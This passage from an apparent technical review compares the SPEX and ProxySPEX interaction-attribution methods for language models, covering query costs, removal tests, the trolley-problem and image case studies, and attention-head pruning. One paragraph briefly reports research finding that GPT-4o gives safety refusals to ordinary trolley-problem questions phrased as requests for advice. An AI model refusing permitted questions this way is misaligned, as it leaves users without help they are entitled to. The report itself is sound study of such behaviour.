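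Equal budgets put SPEX at a disadvantage because they leave it with few bins. The largest ProxySPEX budget for 100 features is about 5,300 queries. With three matrices and 40 shifts, SPEX can use at most b = 5 within that budget, which gives it 32 bins per matrix instead of 256. The smallest budget, 1,300 queries, allows b = 3 and eight bins per matrix. With so few bins, most large coefficients have to share one, which helps explain why SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at large α.

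Butler and colleagues have since repeated the factor of ten without these qualifications in their 2026 article, and so has *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, though the review does point out that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets. The claim seems plausible for the two tasks where Butler and colleagues measured it. For text-generating models, their results support the weaker claim that ProxySPEX gets much more than SPEX out of a few thousand queries.

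Papers on newer methods report further savings. Thies and colleagues found that their method, ProxySHAP, estimated Shapley and Banzhaf interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX at small and large budgets. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) reports a similar advantage for Shapley values on artificial functions of ten features. With 512 queries, its error was 0.010, against 0.085 for KernelSHAP, a standard estimator. But ten features have only 1,024 possible masks, so 512 queries is half of all possible queries. Both comparisons mainly measure error in game-theoretic scores, so they don't show how many queries these methods would save at a given R².

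### Running time

ProxySPEX reduces running time by less than it reduces queries. Butler and colleagues found that, at equal R², ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on DistilBERT and about five times as fast on CLIP. When both methods use the same number of masks, SPEX is often faster, because its decoding takes less time than fitting ProxySPEX's trees. Cross-validation alone requires 90 fits, some with 5,000 trees.

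If SPEX spends nearly all its time on queries and ProxySPEX makes exactly a tenth as many, the ProxySPEX queries take roughly 10% of SPEX's total time. If ProxySPEX is three times as fast overall, it takes 33% of SPEX's total time, so fitting the trees takes the other 23 points, or about 70% of ProxySPEX's running time. If it is five times as fast, fitting the trees takes half its running time. With a model whose queries take much longer, fitting the trees would take a smaller share of the time and the speedup would approach ten. Butler and colleagues do not report timings for the Llama models, where this could be tested.

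Extracting the coefficients can also be slow. A path with 20 splits expands into about a million parity terms, and ProxySPEX can choose trees of unlimited depth. Thies and colleagues avoid this expansion by going through the leaves of the trees once for each group they want to score and adding up the contributions with a closed formula. They report that this is orders of magnitude faster. In their test on 200 images with captions, with about 60 to 72 features each and budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 queries to CLIP, ProxySPEX took about ten times as long to compute as the basic version of ProxySHAP. A user who explains thousands of outputs of a small model would notice the difference, but for a large model the queries would still take most of the time.

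### One answer from a commercial model

Commercial providers charge by the token, so the cost of a query depends on the length of the prompt. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The input cost of a 1,000-token prompt is therefore one cent, and a one-word answer such as "True" adds almost nothing.

A prompt of that length has about 750 words, or 40 sentences. Replacing a word with a placeholder does not shorten the prompt much, so each masked version also costs about a cent.

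| Features | Method | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 sentences | ProxySPEX, α = 2 | 426 | $4 |
| 40 sentences | ProxySPEX, α = 8 | 1,703 | $17 |
| 40 sentences | SPEX, b = 4 | 1,728 | $17 |
| 40 sentences | SPEX, b = 8 | 27,648 | $276 |
| 750 words | SPEX, b = 4 | 2,448 | $24 |
| 750 words | ProxySPEX, α = 2 | 14,326 | $143 |
| 750 words | SPEX, b = 8 | 39,168 | $392 |
| 750 words | ProxySPEX, α = 8 | 57,304 | $573 |

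These settings do not produce equally good surrogates, so the cheapest row isn't necessarily the best value. Using sentences instead of words as features makes ProxySPEX more than 30 times cheaper, but it can then no longer find interactions between words within a sentence, such as "never" and "fails". When the features are words, doubling the prompt's length doubles the price of each ProxySPEX query and slightly more than doubles the number of queries. For SPEX with a fixed b, only the price per query doubles.

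OpenAI halves the price for requests submitted in batches. It charges a tenth as much for cached input, but caching requires prompts that begin with the same text, and random masks usually change the first few words. Using a smaller model saves more. OpenAI's token rates for ChatGPT list GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens, which would lower the range in the table to about $1 to $115.

Reasoning can increase the cost. The lowest reasoning setting listed for Astra is "low", and 200 reasoning tokens per query would cost another cent, doubling every figure in the table. Reasoning can also add noise to the value function f(S). If the model writes a different chain of reasoning each time, the probability of the final answer varies even when the mask stays the same.

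Besides price, access to log-probabilities can be an obstacle, because the usual value functions need them. To explain an answer by GPT-4o mini, Kang and colleagues took the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", which requires only the probabilities of two possible first words. For longer answers, the interface has to score a saved answer that the model may no longer give once half the prompt is missing, so probabilities for the text the model actually generates are not enough. Users cannot tell from a price list whether a model provides the log-probabilities they need, so they have to confirm this for the exact model and reasoning setting before budgeting.

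Without log-probabilities, a user can run each masked prompt several times and count how often each answer appears. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 runs per mask, which would raise the cost of the explanation from $4 to over $400. Fewer runs may be enough, since both methods average over many masks, but neither paper tests this. Kang and colleagues also mention value functions that need only the generated text and measure how similar it is to the original answer. Generating a 100-token answer adds half a cent per query.

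Open models are much cheaper to explain. In their experiments on attention heads, Butler and colleagues ran 120 exam questions through Llama-3.1-8B in about 1.7 seconds on one H100 GPU. At that rate, with prompts of similar length, 5,300 queries would take just over a minute and 31,488 about seven and a half minutes.

### Parallel, reused and adaptive queries

Neither method needs the result of one query to choose the next mask, so a user with enough hardware can run all the queries at once. This shortens the wait without lowering the cost, although it makes the batch discount easy to use. The 90 tree fits can also run in parallel, but the trees within each fit must be built in order because each one corrects the ones before it.

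Queries made with random masks are easier to reuse than those made with SPEX's designed masks. LASSO, ProxySPEX and any later method that learns from random masks can all use the same queries. Butler and colleagues, for example, analysed 300,000 image classifiers that another team had already trained on random halves of a dataset. SPEX could not have used those results, because its decoder requires particular combinations of masks. Thies and colleagues use every query twice, first to fit the trees and then to estimate what the trees missed. But outputs for one prompt can't be used to explain another, so explaining a thousand different prompts requires a thousand sets of queries.

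Checking a surrogate on new masks costs extra. The 1,000 test masks that Butler and colleagues used per input would cost $10 on Astra, which is more than the cheapest explanation in the table. The 10,000 used in the SPEX experiments would cost $100. ProxySPEX users can get a rough estimate of R² for free from cross-validation.

Adaptive masking, which both teams leave to future work, would use the first outputs to choose the next masks. For a 300-word review, a first round might identify 30 words that matter. A second round could vary only those 30 and keep the other 270 in place. The ProxySPEX rule with α = 8 gives about 1,200 queries for 30 words, compared with 19,700 for all 300. Kang and colleagues cite two methods for scoring single features that already do something similar, starting with whole paragraphs and moving on to sentences or words.

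The saving depends on the first round finding the right words. A word that matters only in combination with others can look unimportant on its own, and a method that drops it early will never find the interaction. Keeping 270 words in place also changes what the coefficients measure, because they no longer average over the presence and absence of those words. This makes no difference if the words have no effect, but if they do, the second-round surrogate describes the model only near the full text. That may be an improvement for someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer. Adaptive methods also lose some of the speed of running everything in parallel, because each round needs the outputs of the previous one.

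## Whether the interactions found matter to the answer

A surrogate can predict a model's outputs under random masks and still be of little use to someone who wants to understand one answer. R² measures only how well the surrogate predicts, not whether removing the features it identifies changes the model's output or whether the groups it finds make sense to a person. Kang et al. and Butler et al. tested removal on all their datasets, but their only evidence that the groups make sense is one comparison with human labels and a handful of examples.

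### Removing the features that matter most

In the removal test, the experimenter uses the surrogate to find the r features whose removal should change the output most, removes them from the real input, and queries the model. The score is the relative change in the model's output:

Rem(r) = |f(all) − f(S*)| / |f(all)|

Here f(all) is the output on the full input, and S* is the set of n − r features that remain. When r is small, S* contains nearly all the features. The random masks used for R² almost never keep that many, so the surrogate has to extrapolate.

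Suppose a prompt contains three documents. Documents 1 and 2 state the same fact, and having at least one of them raises f by 1. Document 3 raises f by 0.6 regardless of the others, so f(all) is 1.6. The Banzhaf values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. If two documents are to be removed, a marginal method selects document 3 and one of the duplicates. The output falls by only 0.6, because the other duplicate still supplies the fact. A surrogate that includes the interaction selects both duplicates, and the output falls by 1. Dividing each drop by f(all) gives scores of 0.375 for the marginal method and 0.625 for the surrogate.

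Document 3 is the best single document to remove, but the best pair to remove does not include it. A search that adds one feature at a time can therefore miss the best set. Checking every set is infeasible, because a 300-word review has about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ sets of ten words.

Butler and colleagues turn the search into an integer linear program, a type of problem for which general-purpose solvers exist. Its variables are whole numbers, and its objective and constraints are linear. They first convert the surrogate from parity functions to ANDs. If xᵢ is 1 when the prompt keeps document i and 0 otherwise, the surrogate in the example is

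f̂ = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.6x₃

The product x₁x₂ is not linear, so a new variable y, which can only be 0 or 1, replaces it under three constraints: y ≤ x₁, y ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 + y. The first two make y equal 0 if either document is missing, and the last makes it equal 1 if both are present. A further constraint, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, keeps exactly one document. The solver finds that keeping document 3 gives the lowest output, 0.6. The score counts changes in either direction, so a complete search also looks for the highest output.

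This program stays small because the surrogate is sparse. A group of five features needs at most 31 variables, one for each non-empty subset, so 200 such groups need at most 6,200. Butler and colleagues report that solving the program takes negligible time compared with querying the model and fitting the trees.

The table summarises the results. The last two columns are for a budget of 8n log₂ n queries.

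| Dataset | SPEX, 32–63 features | SPEX, longer inputs | ProxySPEX against LASSO | SPEX against LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | level with second-order indices | ahead of marginal methods | ahead | ahead |
| DROP | ahead of all other methods | ahead of marginal methods | ahead | not ahead |
| HotpotQA | ahead of all other methods | ahead of marginal methods | ahead | not ahead |
| MS-COCO | – | – | ahead | not ahead |

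Both papers present these results as graphs. Butler and colleagues write in their abstract that the features ProxySPEX selects influence the output over 20% more than those marginal methods select.

SPEX's poor performance is attributed to a shortage of masks. That is plausible for HotpotQA and the captions, where the budget is only a few thousand queries. It is less convincing for DROP, because SPEX beat LASSO on the film reviews, which are as long as the DROP passages and had the same budget, but not on DROP. Even with more queries, SPEX's R² was barely higher than that of linear methods on DROP passages of this length, so the task seems to be part of the problem.

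When the value function is a log-probability, the removal score becomes very large if the model is nearly certain of its answer, because the denominator, f(all), is then close to zero. A fall from −0.05 to −2.05 gives a score of 40, while an equal fall from −1 to −3 gives a score of 2. A few confident answers could therefore dominate an average over many inputs.

Still, the test intervenes on the model itself, and it penalises surrogates that overestimate effects. The search picks the set with the largest predicted effect, so it tends to pick sets whose effect the surrogate overestimates, and the query then measures the true effect. A good score means that the interaction terms helped to choose influential features, but it doesn't confirm any particular interaction.

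### Agreement with human labels

In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences that a reader needs to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the 10 highest-ranked interactions, calculated the share of each one's sentences that the annotators had marked, and averaged the shares. An interaction between two marked sentences and one unmarked sentence, for example, contributes 2/3. They compared SPEX with Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shapley, using the third-order version of both because no question in their tests needs more than three sentences.

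SPEX had the highest score at every number of queries tested. It came close to its maximum score with few queries, while the other two methods needed many more to approach that score. The scores appear only in a graph. In the R² experiments, third-order indices were feasible for inputs of up to 31 sentences, so this comparison probably covers only short inputs too.

When r is 10, the highest possible score is 0.925 with three marked sentences and about 0.77 with two. A score of 1 is impossible because even three marked sentences form only seven groups, so at least three of the top ten groups must include an unmarked sentence. If three of 31 sentences are marked, groups chosen at random would score about 0.1.

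A single marked sentence counts as a perfect match, so a method can score well without finding any interaction between marked sentences. The score may also favour parity functions, whose weights are the Fourier coefficients. If a model's output depends on all three marked sentences being present together, it is an AND, and all seven groups of those sentences have Fourier coefficients of equal size. These groups could fill seven of the top ten places with perfect matches. Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shapley represent the same AND with one coefficient, which leaves nine places for the next-largest coefficients. If the SPEX ranking used Fourier coefficients, some of its lead comes from this difference. Converting the SPEX surrogate to a third-order Faith-Banzhaf index before ranking would remove the advantage.

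Kang and colleagues also show one long example, with 128 sentences. The strongest third-order interaction that SPEX found consists of exactly the three marked sentences, which is very unlikely to be chance because there are 341,376 possible groups of three. The other third-order methods could not run at this length. But the researchers chose this example, and they don't report how often SPEX does as well on other long inputs.

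The labels mark the sentences a person needs to answer the question, which may differ from the ones the model uses. The model may have memorized a fact from Wikipedia, or it may guess the answer from the question's wording. An accurate explanation would then leave out some marked sentences and get a low score. There is also no reason to expect the marked sentences to explain a wrong answer from the model.

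The labels also mark only sentences, so they don't show whether the sentences interact. The annotators would have marked the same three even if each made the answer more likely independently of the others. Removing every combination of the three from the prompt would show whether they interact for a given question, and it takes only eight queries.

### The altered trolley problem

In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one person. Kang and colleagues used a version without the dilemma. The trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever may strain the bystander, who hasn't stretched yet. The model has to answer "True" or "False" to the statement "You should not pull the lever." The correct answer is "True", but GPT-4o mini answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

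SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", and its scores suggested that the last sentence, about stretching, helped the model. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". The story's 47 words form about 178,000 groups of four. Kang and colleagues note that these four words are typical of the original problem and suggest that the model may be overfit to it. The model may be answering the familiar puzzle instead of the one in the prompt.

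The SPEX paper does not test this reading, but Butler and colleagues do in their 2026 article. Replacing "trolley" alone with a synonym such as "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, even though SHAP had ranked it as the most harmful word. Replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This test has an advantage over masking because the prompt remains ordinary English with the same meaning.

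Replacing all four words with synonyms does not isolate the interaction, because it also changes the effects of single words, pairs and triples. The result would be the same if only "pulling" and "lever" mattered. Measuring the interaction requires 16 versions of the prompt, one for each combination of original words and synonyms. At 100 runs per version, that is 1,600 short queries. Butler and colleagues don't give the number of runs behind their result, and they report no control in which they replaced four other words.

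A control would be useful because the wording of a moral dilemma can change a model's answer for other reasons. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that GPT-4o rarely gave utilitarian answers to the ordinary trolley problem when the prompt asked "Should I…?", but 99% of its answers were utilitarian when the prompt asked "Is it morally permissible…?" He attributes the difference to safety refusals, which the model gives when a prompt seems to ask for advice. He tested a larger model on the unaltered puzzle, and the SPEX prompt allowed only "True" or "False". But that prompt also contained "should", along with a "not" that makes the statement harder to judge. Dropping the "not" would show whether GPT-4o mini favoured pulling the lever or just favoured the answer "False".

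Kang and colleagues gave the same puzzle to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 runs. It failed about as often as GPT-4o mini, but different words seemed to mislead it. Many words in the last sentence had negative effects individually, and "you", "haven't" and "yet" had a sizeable third-order interaction. The story's first word, "A", also had a strong negative interaction with "trolley", but this interaction has no obvious meaning.

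The researchers then deleted the last sentence, and accuracy rose 9 points to 20.8%. They had not expected this, because the risk of strain is one more reason not to pull the lever. If the 20.8% also comes from 1,000 runs, the increase is more than five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The result supports the finding that the last sentence as a whole misled the model, although the model was still wrong almost four times out of five without it. The deletion does not test the interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet".

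### A dog and a basketball

The third case is an image of a dog playing with a basketball. Kang and colleagues asked LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that takes images and text, what the image showed. The model replied, "A dog playing with a basketball." They divided the image into 48 patches, blurred different combinations of them, and measured the log-probability of that reply.

SHAP gave high scores to the patches with the dog and the ball. SPEX also found positive interactions between the dog and the ball, and negative ones between different parts of the dog. The negative interactions make sense because the dog's body adds less information when its head is already visible. The researchers conclude from the positive ones that the model recognises the two objects and also understands that the dog is playing with the ball.

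The positive interactions are more informative because the researchers used log-probabilities rather than probabilities. Suppose a model recognises the two objects independently, and seeing each one raises the probability of its part of the reply from 0.1 to 0.9. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.81 with both objects visible, 0.09 with one and 0.01 with neither. The interaction is 0.81 − 0.09 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.64, even though the model doesn't connect the objects. With log-probabilities, the two effects add and the interaction is zero, so independent recognition of this kind can't explain the positive interactions the researchers found.

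Other explanations are possible. A clearly visible ball might help the model identify a partly blurred animal, for instance, or the model might expect any dog near a ball to be playing with it. Testing the model on a picture of a dog asleep beside a basketball would help show whether it understands what the dog is doing. The researchers report no such test, so any explanation of this case is only an interpretation.

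All three models in these cases date from 2024. Newer models may solve the altered puzzle, or may get it wrong because of other words.

### Whether people can use a list of interactions

Neither paper includes a user study. Kang and colleagues warn that reviewing interactions by hand can be slow, that the best way to display them differs between text and images, and that users should not read too much into the results. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to understand than scores for single features. Part of the difficulty is that the groups overlap. If "never" appears in a dozen groups, a reader has to add up a dozen terms, some positive and some negative, to learn what happens without it.

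Research on other kinds of models suggests that this is a serious obstacle. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users, only a few participants could correctly read a heatmap of how two features interacted. Participants wanted to choose which pairs to look at, and the study recommends that software point users to the most significant ones. SPEX and ProxySPEX already rank interactions by magnitude, but one interaction can involve five or more features. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that interactions of several features are often hard to visualise and calls for more advanced user studies.

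Even scores for single features may not help people much. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a large experiment in which some participants received a placebo explanation. Real feature attributions improved decisions only slightly, and in some cases made them worse. Interactions contain more information but are harder to understand, so a user study could find that they help people more than single-feature scores do, or less.

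More recent work on presenting interactions has not filled this gap. *FINCH* (2025) describes a tool for visualising higher-order interactions, with requirements drawn from the literature and from discussions with three machine learning experts. The experts wanted to see whether each interaction raised or lowered the prediction, and what was unusual about the case at hand. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares several types of explanation using automated measures, finds that no method is best on every property, and leaves human evaluation to later work.

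### An assessment by one of the developers

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Nicolas Sanchez and Bin Yu propose five tiers of evidence for judging interpretation methods and grade SPEX on each. Yu co-wrote the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers. The table compares their grades for SPEX with those for iterative random forests (iRF), a method Yu helped develop for finding interactions in biological data.

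| Tier | Main requirement | SPEX | iRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | an accurate model and a faithful explanation that is relevant to the task | partial | robust |
| 2 | systematic review against independent expert knowledge | partial | partial |
| 3 | stable results that different readers understand in the same way | unaddressed | robust |
| 4 | evidence from many datasets and settings | partial | partial |
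| 5 | interventions with confirmed benefits | unaddressed | robust |

Sanchez and Yu's assessment of SPEX concentrates on HotpotQA. They credit it with higher faithfulness than marginal methods and with working on any model whose inputs can be masked. But they point out that researchers have tested it on only a handful of datasets, while their fourth tier requires dozens of tasks. They also find that the interactions are hard to interpret and that the human labels match them poorly. They describe these labels as a flat set of words, though the SPEX experiment used marked sentences. The objection still applies, because a list of sentences doesn't specify how the sentences combine.

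On the fifth tier, Sanchez and Yu conclude that SPEX can help people detect faulty reasoning but has not led to proven improvements in a model. The trolley experiment does not change this, because rewording one prompt whose correct answer is already known fixes only that prompt, not the model. Removing attention heads, covered in the next section, comes closer to improving a model, but Sanchez and Yu do not discuss it.

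For comparison, Sanchez and Yu cite a study of heart disease in which laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene interactions that a version of iRF had suggested. This comparison is not neutral, since they write that iRF inspired the principles behind their tiers. They also call their assessments of the other methods brief demonstrations. Their criticisms of SPEX are easier to trust, because Yu has little reason to undersell her own work.

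The failing grade on the third tier concerns whether repeated runs find the same interactions, which would be fairly easy to test. Both algorithms use randomness, SPEX in its matrices and ProxySPEX in its masks, so two runs on the same input can produce different lists of interactions. Neither paper reports how much the lists differ. Two surrogates can both have a good R² and still differ in their individual coefficients.

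iRF deals with this by repeating its analysis on random resamples of the data and keeping only the interactions that recur. A ProxySPEX user could do the same without querying the model again, by resampling the masks, refitting the trees and counting how often each group returns. SPEX would need a new set of designed masks, and new queries, for each repetition.

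## Interactions among attention heads and training examples

ProxySPEX works on anything with removable parts, as long as the result of removing them can be measured as a single number. Butler and colleagues used it to study the attention heads of a language model and the training images of an image classifier. The masks, tree fitting and coefficient extraction are the same as for words, but removal differs. Removing a word changes the model's input, removing a head changes the model itself, and removing a training image requires training a new model without it.

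### Switching off heads in Llama

An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that collects information from other positions in the text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Butler and colleagues studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as three separate groups, treating each of the 96 heads in a group as a feature.

To remove a head, they set its output to zero. Removing many heads shrinks the layer's combined output, so they divided that output by the fraction of the layer's heads they kept. For example, if 16 of 32 heads remain, the combined output is doubled. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (Liu and Liu, 2025) makes a similar correction because removing heads changes the magnitude of the signals inside the model.

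The value function f(S) is the model's accuracy on 120 high-school US history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, so the surrogate describes how the heads affect performance on a subject, not why the model gave a particular answer. Evaluating the 5,000 random masks for each layer group took about 2.5 hours, at about 1.7 seconds per mask. With 96 features, 5,000 masks correspond to α = 7.9, close to the largest budget in the experiments on text.

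Butler and colleagues then pruned the model with the surrogate, permanently removing some heads. They used the integer program from their removal test to search for the sets of heads with the highest predicted accuracy when 50%, 66% or 83% of the 96 heads remain. They did the same with LASSO. A third method, best-of-N, draws 5,000 random sets of the required size and keeps the one that scores best on the 120 questions. They then tested all the pruned models on the subject's other 111 questions.

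ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy in every comparison. The table gives the range of gains marked on Butler and colleagues' graph for the three pruning levels. It also shows how much of each surrogate's variance comes from single heads, interactions within one layer, and interactions across layers.

| Layers | Gain in accuracy | Single heads | Within a layer | Across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
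| 1–3 | 2–11% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 1–6% | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 1–3% | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The nine gains average 4%. Butler and colleagues don't specify in the text which baseline the gains are measured against, or whether they are percentage points. If they are, the smallest gains amount to one question out of 111 and the largest to 12.

A model that answers about 75% of 111 questions correctly has a standard error of about 4 points. Because two pruned models answer the same questions, the standard error of the gap between them depends on how often only one of them is right. If that happens on 20 questions, it is also about 4 points. The largest gain is then hard to attribute to chance, although selecting the best of nine gains makes a large one more likely. Gains of 1 to 3 points are weak evidence on their own.

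All nine comparisons favour ProxySPEX, which would happen by chance once in 512 times if they were independent. They aren't, because they share the same test questions and the three comparisons in each layer group use the same surrogates. The results make it likely that interactions help with pruning on this subject, but don't show by how much. Repeating the experiment on other MMLU subjects or with a second model would settle this better than using more masks.

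The pruning task is also easier than "half the heads" suggests, because the 48 heads removed are less than 5% of the model's 1,024. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* reports that more than 12% of heads are inactive on average, and that removing them can leave MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. However, Butler and colleagues removed all 48 heads from the same three layers, so they could not choose the most dispensable heads in the whole model.

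In their 2026 article, Butler and colleagues add that pruning with ProxySPEX can make the model more accurate than with all its heads, but they give no figure. Some independent evidence suggests that removing heads can help. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) describes a system that chooses which heads to remove for each maths question, and reports higher accuracy than ordinary best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates several answers to choose from. Butler and colleagues, however, remove the same heads for every question. On 111 questions, an improvement of a few points could easily be due to chance.

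In an early version of the ProxySPEX abstract, Butler and colleagues claimed that interactions between attention heads allow more aggressive pruning than marginal methods do. The abstract published by NeurIPS omits this claim and mentions only that they found interactions between heads.

### Why later layers seem to interact more

The share of variance due to interactions rises from 20% in the first layers to 49% in the last, almost entirely because of interactions between heads in the same layer. These within-layer interactions account for more variance than the number of possible pairs would suggest. Three layers of 32 heads have 1,488 pairs within a layer and 3,072 pairs across layers. If all the interactions were pairs, the average within-layer pair in layers 30–32 would account for eight times as much variance as the average across-layer pair, compared with 1.4 times as much in layers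 1–3.

Butler and colleagues conclude that heads in early layers contribute largely independently. Another possible explanation is that one head is so important that it hides the effects of the rest. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that removing a single head in the second layer of the same Llama model lowered accuracy on all of MMLU from 68% to 23%, about what guessing would give.

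That head belongs to the first of the three layer groups, and a random mask removes it half the time. If it is as important for the history questions, roughly half of the 5,000 masks gave accuracies near 25%, and this one head accounts for most of the variance. The 80% share for single heads would then come mostly from this head and be little evidence of how the other 95 combine. Fitting a surrogate only to masks that keep the head would show whether the others act independently.

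The rescaling may also create interactions within layers. If a mask keeps 16 heads in a layer, removing one more raises the scaling factor from 2 to 2.13, which makes the output of each of the other 15 heads about 7% larger. The effect of any head therefore depends on how many others the mask keeps in the same layer, even if the heads don't otherwise interact. The rescaling doesn't link heads in different layers this way, because each layer has its own factor. It was the same in all three groups, so it doesn't by itself explain why the within-layer share grows with depth, though its effect could be larger in some layers than in others.

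There are also reasons to expect real interactions within a layer. Llama uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads in a layer share their key and value computations and differ only in their queries. Bair and colleagues sometimes found several heads for the same task in one group.

Butler and colleagues report how the variance is divided, but not the total variance or the R² of these surrogates. If removing heads from the last layers hardly changes the accuracy, a 39% share could reflect a very small effect.

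Zeroing heads raises a more general problem, because the model was never trained with missing heads. When half the heads of three layers are at zero and the others are at double strength, later layers receive signals unlike any they have processed before. One alternative is to replace a head's output with its average. Bair and colleagues compared the two methods on five heads that matter for arithmetic. Zeroing them lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, by 40.6 points, and averaging lowered it by 36.3, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The choice therefore matters little for a handful of heads, but the comparison doesn't cover masks that remove 48 heads.

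### When scores for single heads are enough

Bair and colleagues looked for the heads a model needs for a particular skill, and they argue that this doesn't require modelling interactions. Their method also measures accuracy with random sets of heads removed, but each mask removes only 1% to 5% of the heads in the entire model. The masks are balanced so that each head is removed about equally often. LASSO then gives each head a score, and the method selects the five heads with the most negative scores as the heads for the task.

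For maths problems in Llama-3.1-8B, 100 masks, each removing about 20 heads, were enough. Zeroing the five heads the method found lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 41 points and the average on four general benchmarks by one point. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points.

Bair and colleagues also ran ProxySPEX on this task. The table shows accuracy after zeroing the five heads each method chose, so a lower score on the two maths tests means a better choice.

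| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | GSM8K | Arithmetic | Change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads removed | – | – | 78.5% | 85.3% | – |
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 36.6% | 24.1% | +4.7 points |
| Bair and colleagues | 1,024 | 300 | 37.4% | 24.1% | −1.1 points |
| Bair and colleagues | 1,024 | 100 | 44.4% | 39.2% | −1.0 points |

With 300 evaluations, Bair and colleagues' method matched ProxySPEX with 500 while searching more than ten times as many heads. But they gave ProxySPEX only a tenth of the 5,000 masks that Butler and colleagues used per layer group, citing limited computing resources. For 96 features, 500 masks correspond to α = 0.8, well below the range of 2 to 8 in the main experiments.

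Bair and colleagues had ProxySPEX search only the 96 heads in layers 14 to 16. This kept it from picking useful heads in other layers, but it also helped, because in their numbering those layers contain the two most important maths heads in the model. They don't explain how they turned the ProxySPEX surrogate into a list of five heads, or whether they used the interactions to do so.

The table gives one result per method, and results vary considerably between runs. In a separate test with three random seeds, the first-order method with 300 masks lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 52 points, compared with 41 in the table, so its advantage over ProxySPEX may be larger than the table shows. The general score for ProxySPEX is odd, because every other set of five heads that Bair and colleagues report for this model lowered that score.

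Their method assumes that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up, and it treats interactions as noise. But the paper's results show a large interaction between the two main maths heads, L15H13 and L16H21. Removing L15H13 alone lowers the GSM8K score by 28 points. A search that removed one head at a time ranked L16H21 even higher, so removing it alone should lower the score by about as much. If the effects added up, removing both would lower the score by about 56 points, but the actual drop is only 35.

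Earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues on the same model suggests why. L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. If the model can't read one of the numbers, it already gets many sums wrong, so losing the other makes less difference. The two heads are synergistic, because each contributes more when the other is present. A first-order method can still find them, since removing either one alone clearly hurts performance.

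Redundant heads are harder to find. Suppose two heads do the same job, and accuracy falls by 20 points only when both are removed. A search that removes one head at a time would miss this effect. Masks that remove only a small share of the heads also usually miss it, as they do with two redundant documents in a long prompt, because they rarely remove both. If each mask removes 2% of the heads, only about one mask in 2,500 removes both.

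LASSO can detect such a pair if the masks remove half the heads, and would give each head a score of 10 points. These scores correctly show that the heads matter, but not that either can replace the other. Their interchangeability is the important fact for pruning, because removing the first head loses no points and removing the second loses 20. Dasu and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of work that prunes heads to make models fairer. They point out that scoring each head separately misses the effects of combinations, and propose a randomised search over combinations instead.

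There is some evidence that interactions matter even for finding five heads. Bair and colleagues compared two exhaustive searches. One scores all 1,024 heads once and takes the top five, while the other removes the top-scoring head, rescores the rest and repeats. The second search did more damage on all four tasks they tried.

| Accuracy lost after zeroing five heads | Scored once | Rescored after each removal | First-order method, light masks |
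|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 47.9 points | 55.4 points | 48.4 points |
| Coding | 17.0 points | 20.0 points | 16.0 points |
| Swearing | 59.9 points | 87.5 points | 85.4 points |
| Rhyming | 43.4 points | 59.3 points | 34.5 points |

Rescoring accounts for the heads already removed, so interactions are a likely reason for its advantage. Noise may also contribute, because the searches scored heads on small samples, with only six prompts for swearing. Rescoring also takes 5,120 evaluations, while the first-order method used 100 or 200 on these tasks.

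First-order scores should therefore suffice for finding a few heads that each matter individually while the rest of the model stays intact. Interactions become more important when removing dozens of heads, because the choice then depends on which heads can substitute for each other. Bair and colleagues note that the heads they find are necessary but not sufficient, because a model that kept only those heads performed poorly. Their scores therefore don't identify a set of heads that is enough to keep when pruning, which is what Butler and colleagues wanted to find.

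### Training the same classifier 300,000 times

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as horses, frogs and trucks. This experiment treats each of its 50,000 training images as a feature. To measure f(S), an experimenter trains a new classifier on the images in S and runs it on a test image. The value of f(S) is the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive when the classifier is right.

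Butler and colleagues reused 300,000 ResNet classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues had trained on random halves of the images for a study that used LASSO. Every classifier gives a margin for every test image, so the same models can explain any number of outputs. Butler and colleagues selected 60 test images at random, six from each class, and fitted a surrogate for each image.

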